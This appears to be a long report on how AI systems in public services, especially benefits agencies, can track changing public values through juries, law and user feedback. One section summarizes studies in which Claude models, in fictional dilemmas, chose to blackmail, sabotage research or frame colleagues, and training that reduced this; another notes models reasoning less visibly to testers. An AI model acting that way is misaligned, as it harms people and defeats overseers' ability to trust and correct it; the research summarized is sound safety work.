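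Each simulated person made 20 comparisons between answers to questions such as whether the law should punish blasphemy. Freedman estimated each person's weights from these choices, then used them to rank answers to three new questions, about women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. The estimated weights put a pair of answers in the same order as the true weights 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st, compared with 50% for guessing.

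This is a good result for such a short questionnaire, but the conditions were close to ideal. The simulated people made random mistakes but otherwise followed the exact formula Freedman was fitting. She also used the six concerns as the components instead of learning them from data, so the test skipped the most demanding step.

Freedman then drew 200 juries of 30 people from each century, and 200 mixed juries with ten people from each. She counted their votes under four rules: plurality, instant-runoff, Borda, and Copeland, which favours the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. All four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases for single-century juries, but in only one of three for mixed juries. When mixed juries voted on women's rights, plurality and instant-runoff usually selected an answer that opposed equal rights, while Borda and Copeland usually selected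 one that supported extending the vote to women. Choosing a counting method is therefore part of specifying a model's values, and an agency should have to justify its choice in public.

Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors differ more. This is plausible, but her results only partly support it. For the 20th-century jurors, all four rules gave the same winner on every question, even though those jurors agreed with one another barely more than the mixed jurors did.

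### How far behind can the jury fall?

Freedman also proved a limit on how far a sliding-window jury can drift from the public. For this kind of jury, developers recruit *N* people every year and keep only those from the last ω years, much like a moving average.

Multiplying all of a person's weights by the same number doesn't change how they rank answers, so only the direction of the weights matters. The distance between two people runs from 0 if their priorities are identical to 2 if they are exact opposites. To compare a jury with the public, Freedman uses the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move to match the other group. If the public moves by at most δ a year, then:

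$$\text{distance from jury to public} \le \text{estimation} + \text{sampling} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

The estimation term is the average error in the jurors' fitted weights. It arises because a few comparisons show a person's priorities only roughly. Asking each juror more questions would reduce this error, but recruiting more jurors doesn't remove it.

The sampling term arises because a limited number of jurors can't perfectly represent the population they came from. It shrinks slowly as the jury grows.

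The last term is staleness. Jurors recruited this year are up to date, those from last year may be δ behind, and the oldest may be (ω − 1)δ behind. These amounts average (ω − 1)δ/2.

If the public drifts by 0.02 a year, staleness is at most 4 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.04 with a 5-year window and 10 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.10 with an 11-year window. A distance of 0.04 could mean that every juror's priorities are off by about 2 degrees, or that 2% of jurors hold priorities opposite to those of the people they should represent.

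The longer window provides 2.2 times as many jurors, but that may not be worth the extra staleness. With six components, the theory Freedman uses implies that halving the sampling term takes roughly 32 times as many jurors. If that rate held exactly, moving from 5 years to 11 would cut the sampling term by about 15%. This would offset the extra 0.06 of staleness only if the sampling term started above about 0.4. An agency that wants a larger jury would usually do better to recruit more people each year.

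The bound also depends on a known maximum for yearly drift, but public opinion can shift suddenly. If a scandal moved it by 0.2 in one year, four fifths of a five-year jury would predate the scandal, and staleness would reach about 0.16. The last of those jurors would leave four years later. After such a shock, the agency should shorten the window or replace the whole jury.

### What frozen components cannot express

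Freedman's bound covers only differences that the frozen components can represent. If the public adopted an entirely new value that those components cannot represent, the measured distance could stay at zero.

Suppose two chatbot answers are equally brief and give the same amount of advice, but only one names the regulation it relies on. If brevity and advice are the only components, every possible juror gives the two answers equal scores. Even if people come to care a great deal about seeing the regulation, changing the weights cannot make the scores differ.

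Refitting could even make the system worse. If answers that name a regulation tend to be longer, the new participants' preference for them will look like a preference for length. The system would then reward padding that nobody wanted.

The components can also fail to capture a change in what a value means. Van Der Weij and colleagues give the example of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, which people found intrusive even when it collected no information. A privacy component learned from choices about data sharing would not have flagged it as a problem.

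The witchcraft question in Freedman's test shows another gap, since none of the six components records whether a person thinks witchcraft is real. Under all four voting rules, her simulated 20th-century juries most often elected an answer saying that magistrates have a duty to punish witches. With the average weights she gave that century's traditionalists, this answer scores 4.8, while an answer that defends the accused as innocent scores −0.1. Real traditionalists in the 20th century mostly didn't believe in witches. Some changes in public expectations also come from changes in factual belief. For instance, people may turn against automated fraud checks because they learn how often the checks are wrong.

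Another limit is that a jury can only choose from the answers the language model drafts. If every draft declines to recommend a benefit, even a jury made up entirely of people like Tom will pick one that declines.

An agency can watch for these failures by holding back some of each new participant's answers and checking how well the fitted weights predict them. If accuracy fell from 88% to 75% over several years, the components would probably need relearning. The agency also has to ask some new questions, since the old ones can miss a new concern. ValueMonitor, a tool mentioned by Van Der Weij and colleagues, traces values in written sources even where they aren't named, so a tool like it could suggest what to ask.

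### Should a system follow change or forecast it?

Freedman's system adapts only after values have changed. *ProgressGym* (2024) proposes a more ambitious approach, progress alignment, in which an AI system learns how moral progress happens. It is meant to avoid locking in today's moral mistakes. To support this research, *ProgressGym* provides 18 language models that represent different historical periods, along with text from nine centuries. Its three tasks are to follow changing values, predict how they will change next, and manage the feedback between human and AI values.

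The argument for acting on a forecast is that updates take time. Suppose support for a policy has been rising by 2 points a year and a new value specification takes three years to go live. A system based on the latest survey when work begins will be 6 points behind at launch, while one that extrapolates the trend will be exactly right if the trend continues. If opinion instead starts falling by 2 points a year, the first system will be off by 6 points and the second by 12. If those are the only possibilities, forecasting gives the smaller average error whenever the trend is more likely to continue than to reverse.

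However, reversals are hard to predict. The General Social Survey has tracked American opinion since 1972, and language models have predicted past changes in it about 2.2 times as well as standard statistical extrapolation. Their training data may have included those changes, so the 2024 survey was a fairer test for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model trained before the results existed. It predicted that social attitudes would keep becoming more liberal, but they became less liberal, most of all among Republicans and young adults. This is only one reversal, and newer models may do better, but a system that had acted on the forecast would have moved away from public opinion.

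Even a perfect forecast of future values wouldn't show that they are better than today's. *ProgressGym* is about moral progress, but a model that had learned only to predict change would predict a rise in intolerance as readily as the abolition of slavery. Somebody would still have to judge, by today's values, which changes count as progress.

A public service also owes an explanation to the people it serves now. A claimant has good reason to object if they are denied a hearing because the agency forecasts that the public will probably stop valuing hearings by 2035. The forecast might also come true partly because the agency acted on it.

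Forecasts are still useful for preparation. An agency that expects people to start demanding explanations can add questions about them to its next survey and make sure the software records its reasons. Van Der Weij and colleagues describe a method for thinking this through without a numerical prediction. An agency using it would describe current moral views, imagine the disputes a technology could cause, and then imagine how people might settle them. The agency can do all this and leave the value specification unchanged until the public's views change.

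### Do new values take hold in a trained model?

Some updates require training the language model itself, for example if its drafts never reflect what people now want. After this training, the model may behave as intended in cases that resemble the training examples but go back to its old behaviour in other cases.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

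A quite different kind of example, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice, worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on these examples also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the examples was crucial. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, the rate of unethical choices was 19%.

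In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, so later training does not necessarily undo a change in values.

An agency that wants its chatbot to start giving advice could include the reasons for the change in the training material, along with examples of good advice. It should also test the chatbot on cases unlike those examples. Training on near-copies of the test reduced unethical behaviour on that test but did not improve results on separate audits. An agency that trained and tested on the same kind of question could therefore easily think it had succeeded when it had not.

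These experiments strengthened values that Anthropic already wanted Claude to have. Replacing an established value with a different one may be harder. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on patterns from its original training text. Much of a public-service model's original text would predate the change in public expectations. A chatbot trained to advise on benefits might therefore go back to refusing when someone asks about a new tax credit.

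Evidence from the second half of 2026 is mixed on how well the effects of alignment training generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

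The two findings are compatible, because the agents worked on failures for which researchers had already built good tests. A new public expectation has no such test at first. An agency can improve its chances of a successful update by writing one before training, with help from the people whose views prompted the change.

Testing may also become less reliable. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so testers could learn less from their outputs about why they behave as they do. Anthropic's researchers can look for the cause inside the model, but a government department that rents the model usually can't. The department would need to have the developer check, or keep the values most likely to change outside the model, in instructions or a jury that it controls.

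## Tying a system to law as the law changes

If an agency keeps its system's values outside the model, someone still has to write them down and update them. Legislative anchoring leaves that work to the legislature, so the agency relies on whatever consultation ministers and legislators hold before they make new rules.

### Why take values from law?

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods. Unlike regulation of AI companies, it uses the law to direct what the system itself does. Many of the paper's examples are commercial, such as a coding agent that should respect copyright when it builds a website. The argument for legal alignment is stronger for a benefits office, because its authority to pay or refuse anyone comes only from the law.

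Their main argument is about procedure. People who disagree about what is right can often agree on how to find out what is lawful. In a democracy they also have some say over who makes the law, but nobody elected the staff who write an AI company's specification. The law is also public, so a claimant can read a social security act with some effort, while many of the reward models behind widely used AI systems are closed to outsiders.

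Law also has methods for settling conflicts between values, which a list of principles usually lacks. Suppose a benefits office wants to search claimants' bank records for fraud, which would protect public money but intrude on privacy. A European court would ask whether the search serves a legitimate aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion. Judges may disagree about the answers, but the losing side gets reasons and can usually appeal, and later courts can consult the reasoning.

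*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2024 essay (Caputo 2026), compares AI models with judges. A judge looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to a new case, much as a model extends the patterns in its training data. When several extensions fit equally well, the judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy, and publishes reasons that later judges can use. The comparison is weakest at this last step, because a chatbot's answer to one claimant has no effect on its answer to the next unless somebody records it and makes the system consult the record.

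Law is attractive as an alignment target for a long-running system mainly because other people keep it up to date. Kolt and colleagues write that lawmaking and legal interpretation update the target "automatically", but they add that the legal materials a system relies on and the tests of its compliance need regular updating. Someone must also update the software itself. New technology can also develop faster than the law, which often reacts only after harm has occurred.

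Some researchers call legal alignment a lower bound, because law covers only a small part of what a community values. No statute settles, for example, how a chatbot should speak to a bereaved person. GOV.UK Chat already answers from official guidance. Tying it more closely to law would affect what it tells people about eligibility, but would barely affect its tone or its limit on advice.

Laws can also be unjust. Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned system should clearly refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide. They find it harder to say what it should do about a tax that mainly harms a minority with little political power, since a system that picks which laws to follow undermines their equal application. They suggest international human rights as one possible standard. A benefits agency can also send the affected cases to a person and ask the legislature for an amendment.

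### From an amendment to a decision

Suppose claimants with a job can earn £200 a month before their benefit falls, and lose 50p of benefit for every pound above that. In March 2027 Parliament raises the allowance to £300. Sara earns £500 a month, so the deduction from her benefit should fall from £150 to £100.

Nothing changes for her in March, because the new allowance takes effect on 1 October. If the system applied the allowance early, it would pay her money that no law yet authorised.

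The date a rule takes effect can also change at short notice. Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 29 June, the Council of the EU adopted an amendment postponing them. The law firm Garrigues reports that the official text appeared on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. An agency's software should therefore store the date separately from the rule, so that staff can change the date without changing the rule.

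Officials then write guidance on details the amendment leaves open, such as whether earnings count in the month Sara does the work or the month she gets paid. These choices can matter more to her than the size of the allowance, and a court may later find some of them wrong. If each instruction cites the section of law it is based on, a reviewer can check it against the legal text.

Next, engineers update the system. In a coded calculator, they may only have to change a number. If a language model answers from official text, staff replace the text. But the search index may still hold the old page, or the model may repeat the £200 figure from its training data. Each stored passage needs a start and end date, and the system has to choose passages by the date the question is about, which may not be today.

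Lawyers who did not build the system should work out the correct answers to a set of test cases directly from the law. Sara's case is easy, so better tests include someone who earns exactly £300, someone who gets two pay packets in one month, and someone whose claim began the day before the amendment came into force. The agency should also rerun old cases that the amendment should not affect, and investigate any that come out differently.

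The agency can test the new version in September by running it alongside the old one, without acting on its output, and comparing the results. It can't release the new version to 5% of users first, as a company might with a new feature, because every eligible claimant becomes entitled to the higher allowance on the same day.

### People caught between two rules

Sara's benefit month runs from 15 September to 14 October, so the old rule was in force for 16 of its 30 days and the new rule for 14. The system could deduct £150 under the old rule or £100 under the new one, or it could divide the month by days:

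$$\frac{16\times150+14\times100}{30}\approx £126.67$$

All three are workable, but the legislation should specify which one applies so that the choice isn't left to a programmer. A common solution is to apply the change from the first benefit month that starts on or after the commencement date. This is simple, but it keeps Sara on the old rule for an extra two weeks.

The new allowance doesn't alter earlier months. If Sara appeals in 2029 about her payment for May 2027, the tribunal will apply the £200 allowance. Under Britain's Interpretation Act 1978, repealing a law does not affect the rights and liabilities people already have under it, unless the new law shows a contrary intention. If an engineer overwrites 200 with 300, the system can no longer handle old cases correctly, so the agency must keep every old version of a rule and apply the one for the period in question. It should also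 record which version it used for each decision.

An amendment that reduces or removes a benefit is harder to introduce fairly, because people may have accepted a job or signed a lease relying on the old rule. The legislature can exempt existing claimants, but then neighbours in identical circumstances may receive different amounts for years. It can also phase in the loss or pay a temporary top-up.

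When Britain replaced several older benefits with Universal Credit, the government planned top-ups for claimants it moved to the new benefit. Some severely disabled people had to claim Universal Credit earlier because they had moved to another area, and they lost their disability premiums without any top-up. In 2018 the High Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination. Choosing a transitional rule is a value judgement. Even if a survey showed that 70% of people preferred the new benefit, the government would still have to decide how quickly existing claimants should bear its costs.

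### Rules in code or text in a model

Turning a statute into code requires interpretation, even when the statute looks precise. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce speed limits, then applied it to the recorded speeds of a car on an hour-long commute. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit. Giving some of the programmers a specification that lawyers had reviewed reduced the differences but did not remove them.

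Code settles such questions once, for everybody, where a reviewer can find the answer. It suits allowances, dates and thresholds, but works much less well for open-ended terms, such as "good cause" for missing an appointment. If programmers turn "good cause" into a list of five reasons, a claimant with a sixth loses their benefit.

Code can also follow the legal text and still produce an unreasonable result. Universal Credit counts the earnings a claimant receives in each monthly period. Danielle Johnson and three other women had paydays close to the end of their periods. When payday fell on a weekend, their employers paid them early, so the system counted two salaries in one period and none in the next. Their benefit swung from month to month, and they lost money overall. The Department for Work and Pensions argued, among other things, that an exception would be hard to fit into an automated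 system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted the department's reading of the regulations but ruled that its refusal to solve the problem was irrational. The government amended the regulations later that year.

A language model can read a claimant's explanation and compare it with the wording of the statute, without anyone having to reduce "good cause" to a list of accepted reasons. But its answers can vary between runs, and Kolt and colleagues warn that this could make decisions more arbitrary.

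Suppose an office decides 200,000 "good cause" cases a year, and a model gets 97% of them right. Its 6,000 wrong decisions are scattered among all sorts of claimants. A coded list of valid reasons that omits one, which applies in 3% of cases, also gets 6,000 wrong. Those errors all fall on the same kind of claimant, perhaps people who care for a sick relative, which is a serious injustice. But one successful appeal can reveal the omission, and correcting the list once prevents that error in future cases. With the model, thousands of people may each have to appeal separately.

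Replacing the model can also change how the system applies the law. If the new version applies "good cause" more strictly, claimants lose money even though the law has not changed. The agency should therefore treat a new model like an amendment to the law and rerun all its legal test cases before release.

Kolt and colleagues describe hybrid designs in which a trained model reads legal text and a structured program applies the rules. In a benefits office, the model could find the relevant facts in a claimant's letter and look up tribunal decisions on similar facts, while code calculated the deduction. A caseworker could then decide whether the claimant had good cause, at least before any refusal.

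### Old words, new circumstances

From 1920, British rent law allowed a member of a tenant's family to take over certain tenancies when the tenant died. In 1950 the Court of Appeal decided that an unmarried partner did not count as family. By 1975 it had changed its view and accepted a woman who had lived with the tenant for many years. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted a same-sex partner. In all three cases the courts were interpreting the word "family", so software that followed the 1950 decision would have become wrong even though that word had not been amended.

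The American legal scholar William Eskridge defended this kind of change in an article (1987) and a book (1994), both titled *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*. He argued that judges should consider a statute's text, the history of its enactment, and what has happened since. A clear and recent text should usually prevail. As a statute ages and circumstances depart from what its drafters assumed, present conditions should count for more, especially if the wording is vague. Eskridge pointed out that legislators can't foresee everything and often lack the time or the votes to amend old laws. Refusing to adapt a statute can therefore produce a result that neither the legislators who passed it nor the present public would want.

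Originalists reply that legal texts keep the meaning people gave them at adoption. The judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner defend this view in *Reading Law* (2012). Legislators voted for specific words, often after bargaining with opponents who would have rejected anything broader. If judges update the meaning, they change the bargain without a vote, and people can no longer tell in advance what the law requires. A public that wants a different rule can elect representatives to pass one. This view still allows new applications, so an old rule about vehicles can cover electric cars.

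Choosing a theory of interpretation doesn't always determine the result. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on job discrimination "because of sex" protected gay and transgender employees. The Court ruled six to three that it did, and both sides relied on what the words meant in 1964. Instructing a benefits model to be originalist wouldn't resolve that kind of disagreement. Purposivism, which interprets a statute in line with its original purpose, has a similar difficulty. A same-sex partner clearly qualifies under the tenancy rule if its purpose was to stop bereaved people losing their homes, but not if it was to support marriage.

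The originalists' concern about unauthorised change is more serious for software than for judges. A judge who extends the meaning of "family" does so openly, in one case, and a higher court or the legislature can reverse the decision. A model could start reading the word more broadly or narrowly in thousands of cases without anybody noticing. The model should normally apply the courts' settled reading and refer cases that don't fit it to officials who can seek a ruling.

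The drawback is that progress then depends on someone bringing a test case, which poor claimants can rarely afford. Agencies can help by referring doubtful questions to a court or tribunal themselves, where the law allows it, and by paying the claimant's legal costs.

### How closely does law follow public opinion?

Tying a system to law keeps it close to public expectations only if the law itself stays close to them. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested how closely US state law matches public opinion in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). They estimated support in each state for 39 policies in eight areas, including health care, education and abortion. Because national surveys include few people from small states, they used a statistical model to estimate the opinions of different kinds of people, then weighted these estimates to match each state's population.

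States were considerably more likely to have a policy if more of their residents supported it, but state policy agreed with the majority only about half the time.

Laws can follow differences in public opinion and still not match what the public wants. *Responsiveness without Representation* (Simonovits, Guess and Nagler, 2019) found that states whose residents wanted a higher minimum wage tended to have one, but that minimum wages were on average about two dollars lower than residents wanted. For example, if people in two states want $10 and $12 an hour and their laws set $8 and $10, the laws differ by as much as opinion does, but each is two dollars too low for its residents.

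Newer work is more encouraging about whether policy follows public opinion in the long run. Caughey and Warshaw's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018), which covers American states from 1936 to 2014, found that when a state's public was more liberal, its policies tended to become more liberal afterwards, though large shifts took many years of small steps. Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov (2019) also found a strong relationship between opinion and policy in 31 European democracies.

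Some people's views may influence the law more than others'. Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes. The government adopted about 18% of those that a fifth of affluent Americans supported, compared with 45% of those that four fifths supported. After Gilens and Page controlled for the views of affluent people and interest groups, average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics point out that affluent and middle-income Americans agree on around nine in ten proposals, which makes it hard to measure either group's separate influence. The finding is still a reason for concern about benefits law, because the people who depend on it most are poor.

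These studies mostly cover policies that survey companies thought worth asking about. Lax and Phillips found that law matched opinion more often on issues that received more attention. Rules for a benefits system, such as how to treat irregular pay, get very little attention, so they may well be further from public opinion than the studies' overall figures suggest.

Slow lawmaking can protect people from brief swings in public opinion. Suppose a fraud scandal raises support for automatic benefit suspensions from 45% to 60%, and support returns to 45% within 18 months. An agency that consulted the public after six months and took a year to update its system would introduce the suspensions when most people no longer supported them. A legislature that took three years to act would probably never pass them. But if public opinion had instead shifted permanently towards gentler treatment, the three-year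 delay would cause claimants avoidable hardship.

Legislatures sometimes pass laws quickly in response to a scandal. The British Parliament took only weeks to pass the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 after press coverage of several attacks, and the Act has remained in force, with amendments, despite decades of criticism. A law passed in haste can continue to reflect a temporary public mood long after most people have forgotten the scandal. Legislators can limit this risk by giving such a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they vote to keep it.

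The delay is usually worth having for basic rights, because losing the right to an appeal or a hearing during a brief panic could do great harm. For routine settings, such as how many days a claimant has to reply to a letter, it makes more sense for the legislature to set limits and let a minister or agency adjust the settings within them.

Kolt and colleagues add that AI systems may come to help write or interpret the laws that govern them. If an agency's system had drafted a law, the agency could no longer treat that law as an independent standard for the system.

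### Robodebt

An agency can also depart from the law it is supposed to apply, as happened under Australia's Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019. The scheme used data matching and simple arithmetic rather than AI, but the way it failed is relevant to any automated public service.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme's income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991. Under the Act, benefits depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Robodebt instead took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights in that period. If the average was higher than the income the recipient had declared, and the recipient did not explain the difference, the system could register a debt.

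Suppose Liam earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then studies for the other 13, when he claims benefit and correctly reports no earnings. Spread over 26 fortnights, his income is $500 a fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $150, the system calculates that the government overpaid him by:

$$13\times0.5\times(500-150)=\$2{,}275$$

A 10% penalty brings the demand to $2,502.50. Liam actually owes nothing.

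According to the commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen because they were most likely to involve an overpayment. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, the system had registered debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

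The department's officials had been warned about the legal problem. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. In February 2015 ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to the cabinet weeks later claimed that it needed none, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The commission observed that a lawful version would have required changing people's entitlements retrospectively, which would have met opposition in Parliament and among the public.

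Tribunal members repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging could not prove that they existed. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the department's business rules captured the requirements of the law. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in draft that the method was unlawful, and the department never had the advice finalised. Ministers stopped the use of averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, after the government's most senior legal adviser had also concluded that it was unlawful.

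In the Federal Court judgment on the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The court approved $475 million in compensation, on top of about $112 million in 2021. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was meant to save $1.7 billion over five years.

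The automated scheme also failed to apply rules that legislators had developed over decades to fit benefits to irregular earnings. A policy researcher who advised the commission writes in The Conversation that legislators had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980, and that averaging was completely inconsistent with the policies governments had developed since then.

The fault would have shown up if the software had been tested on one person who worked for half the year and its result compared with an answer worked out from the Act. Checking the software only against the department's business rules could not have revealed the fault, because the rules contained the same mistake. But a test would have helped only if people outside the department had seen the result. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* report the finding that the pilot had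 already indicated probably inaccurate debts in 60% of planned cases. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* separately concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make such a departure harder to hide. New budget proposals should include a statement of whether they require a change in the law. Agencies should make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and the tribunal's successor should publish its important first-level decisions on social security. The commission also asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated services and a body to audit them. In March 2026, member of parliament Kate Chaney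 (2026) was still calling for a legislated framework.

### Duties to review systems already in use

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. Under the 2026 amendment, the rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for AI built into certain regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

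Once the rules apply, the company or agency that provides a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The authority that uses the system must also monitor it and tell the provider about risks. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

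This definition gives providers a reason to plan from the start for changing values. Suppose a city allocates social housing with an AI system that gives urgency a weight of 0.5, and the council wants to raise that weight to 0.6. The city can make the change without a new assessment if the provider assessed all weights between 0.3 and 0.7, but it may have to wait for one if the provider assessed only 0.5.

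The Act exempts high-risk systems that were already in use before its rules applied, unless their design changes significantly. This encourages owners to avoid the Act's requirements by leaving older systems unchanged while public expectations change. Public authorities have less freedom to do this. The original Act required their older systems to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hadn't changed, and the European Commission's proposal for the amendment kept that date. Even so, a system that an authority installed in 2020 could run for ten years before it had to comply.

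Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, relies on scheduled reviews. Before a federal department uses an automated system, it must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels based on its likely effects on people. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish the assessment, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. It must regularly check the system's results against the legislation behind the programme. The government reviews the directive itself every two years, and its 2025 revision gave departments a year to make existing systems meet the new requirements.

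The directive does not cover systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020. It is also internal government policy rather than a statute, so a department that ignores it answers mainly to other officials.

Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the EU's AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Canada's directive would cover a similar scheme, since it applies to any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. If the scheme had been regularly checked against the legislation, the first review should have exposed the averaging. But the department would have carried out those checks itself, and the Australian officials responsible had known about the legal problem before the scheme began.

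## Learning continually from users' feedback

People often notice within days when a system starts to treat them badly, while a legal review may come years later. Continual feedback lets an agency adjust the system almost as quickly as people notice the problem, but those who give feedback may want different things from everyone else.

### Six signals and the people behind them

A public service receives several kinds of feedback, many of them without asking:

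| Signal | Whom it represents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Users who bother to click, often because they use the service a lot or feel strongly | Users who get what they need and leave |
| Complaints | Dissatisfied people who know how to complain and think it worth the effort | People who expect no result or fear the consequences |
| Appeals | People with a formal decision against them who know their rights and can meet the deadline | People who give up, and people who gained from a mistake |
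| Staff overrides | Officials, judging the cases they see | Cases that no official checks |
| Repeat contacts | People who still need help and have time to ask again | People who gave up after one attempt |
| Abandonment | Everyone who starts, including people who never comment | The reason they left |

Ratings are the easiest signal to feed into a model, but users rarely give them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 Google software developers who used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated only 0.6% of the exchanges. A language model that looked for praise or frustration in their next message found one or the other in about 8% of exchanges, and frustration was roughly seven times as common as praise. The model's labels matched human reviewers' labels in 75% of a sample.

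This method finds far more feedback, but it measures how people feel about an answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer was right. For example, a claimant can be furious when correctly told why they don't qualify, or grateful when wrongly told that they do.

Abandonment is also hard to interpret. Developers who sounded unhappier in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). If unhappy users drop out, later ratings come from a happier group. In a benefits service, someone who stops halfway through a form may have found the answer elsewhere, or may have lost money they were entitled to.

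### Who stays silent?

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied. If 10% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the share of positive ratings is:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.3}\approx57\%$$

If satisfied users then get bored and only 5% of them keep rating, the share of positive ratings falls to 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A system that learned from these ratings would start correcting a problem that didn't exist.

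People who respond to surveys can also use a service differently from those who don't. In a survey of AI chatbot users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 81% of those who finished the questionnaire used such tools daily, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of those who stopped had rated it, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. For the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service analysed 576 survey responses, fewer than 6 per 100 users.

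The evidence about who stays silent is better for complaints. Gosschalk, Prescott-Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Complaints Research*, surveyed 7,540 British adults for the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints about government departments and the health service in England. Among people who had been unhappy with a public service, 73% of those aged 18 to 29 had not complained, compared with 56% of those in their sixties. Disadvantaged people were not always less likely to complain, since people with a disability or long-term illness were more likely to do so than people without one, and people with three or more children at home were more likely to do so than people with none.

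Of those who hadn't complained, 45% thought nothing would change and 28% feared that complaining would harm the service they received later. This fear was twice as common in households with incomes under £20,000 (38%) as in those with £60,000 or more (19%). A benefits office that treated a lack of complaints as approval would therefore be especially wrong about the people who rely on it most.

People who complain don't represent other users either. In research on its complaints process, DWP, Britain's benefits department, cautions that the findings are mainly negative because of the people it asked, and that most of its customers are satisfied. Even a perfectly representative sample of users would leave out much of the public, including taxpayers, people who never applied, and anyone without a phone that can run the app.

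An agency can correct part of this bias by weighting. If young people make up 20% of users but 10% of raters, each of their ratings can count double. Weighting won't help if the young people who respond differ from those who don't, so the agency also has to contact some of the users who haven't responded. PHSO does something similar with complaints. According to its *Media FAQ*, when it decides which complaints to take further, it considers whether the complainant belongs to a group that is underrepresented among those it receives complaints from.

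The number of complaints that required an investigation by the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) rose from 6,111 in 2020–21 to 9,692 in 2024–25. PHSO thinks that strained services and greater public awareness contributed, but also reports a significant increase in complaints written with generative AI. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO), which covers English councils, received 33% more complaints in 2025–26 than a year earlier, according to its *What are people complaining about?*. If complaining becomes easier, the number of complaints can rise sharply even when services and expectations stay the same.

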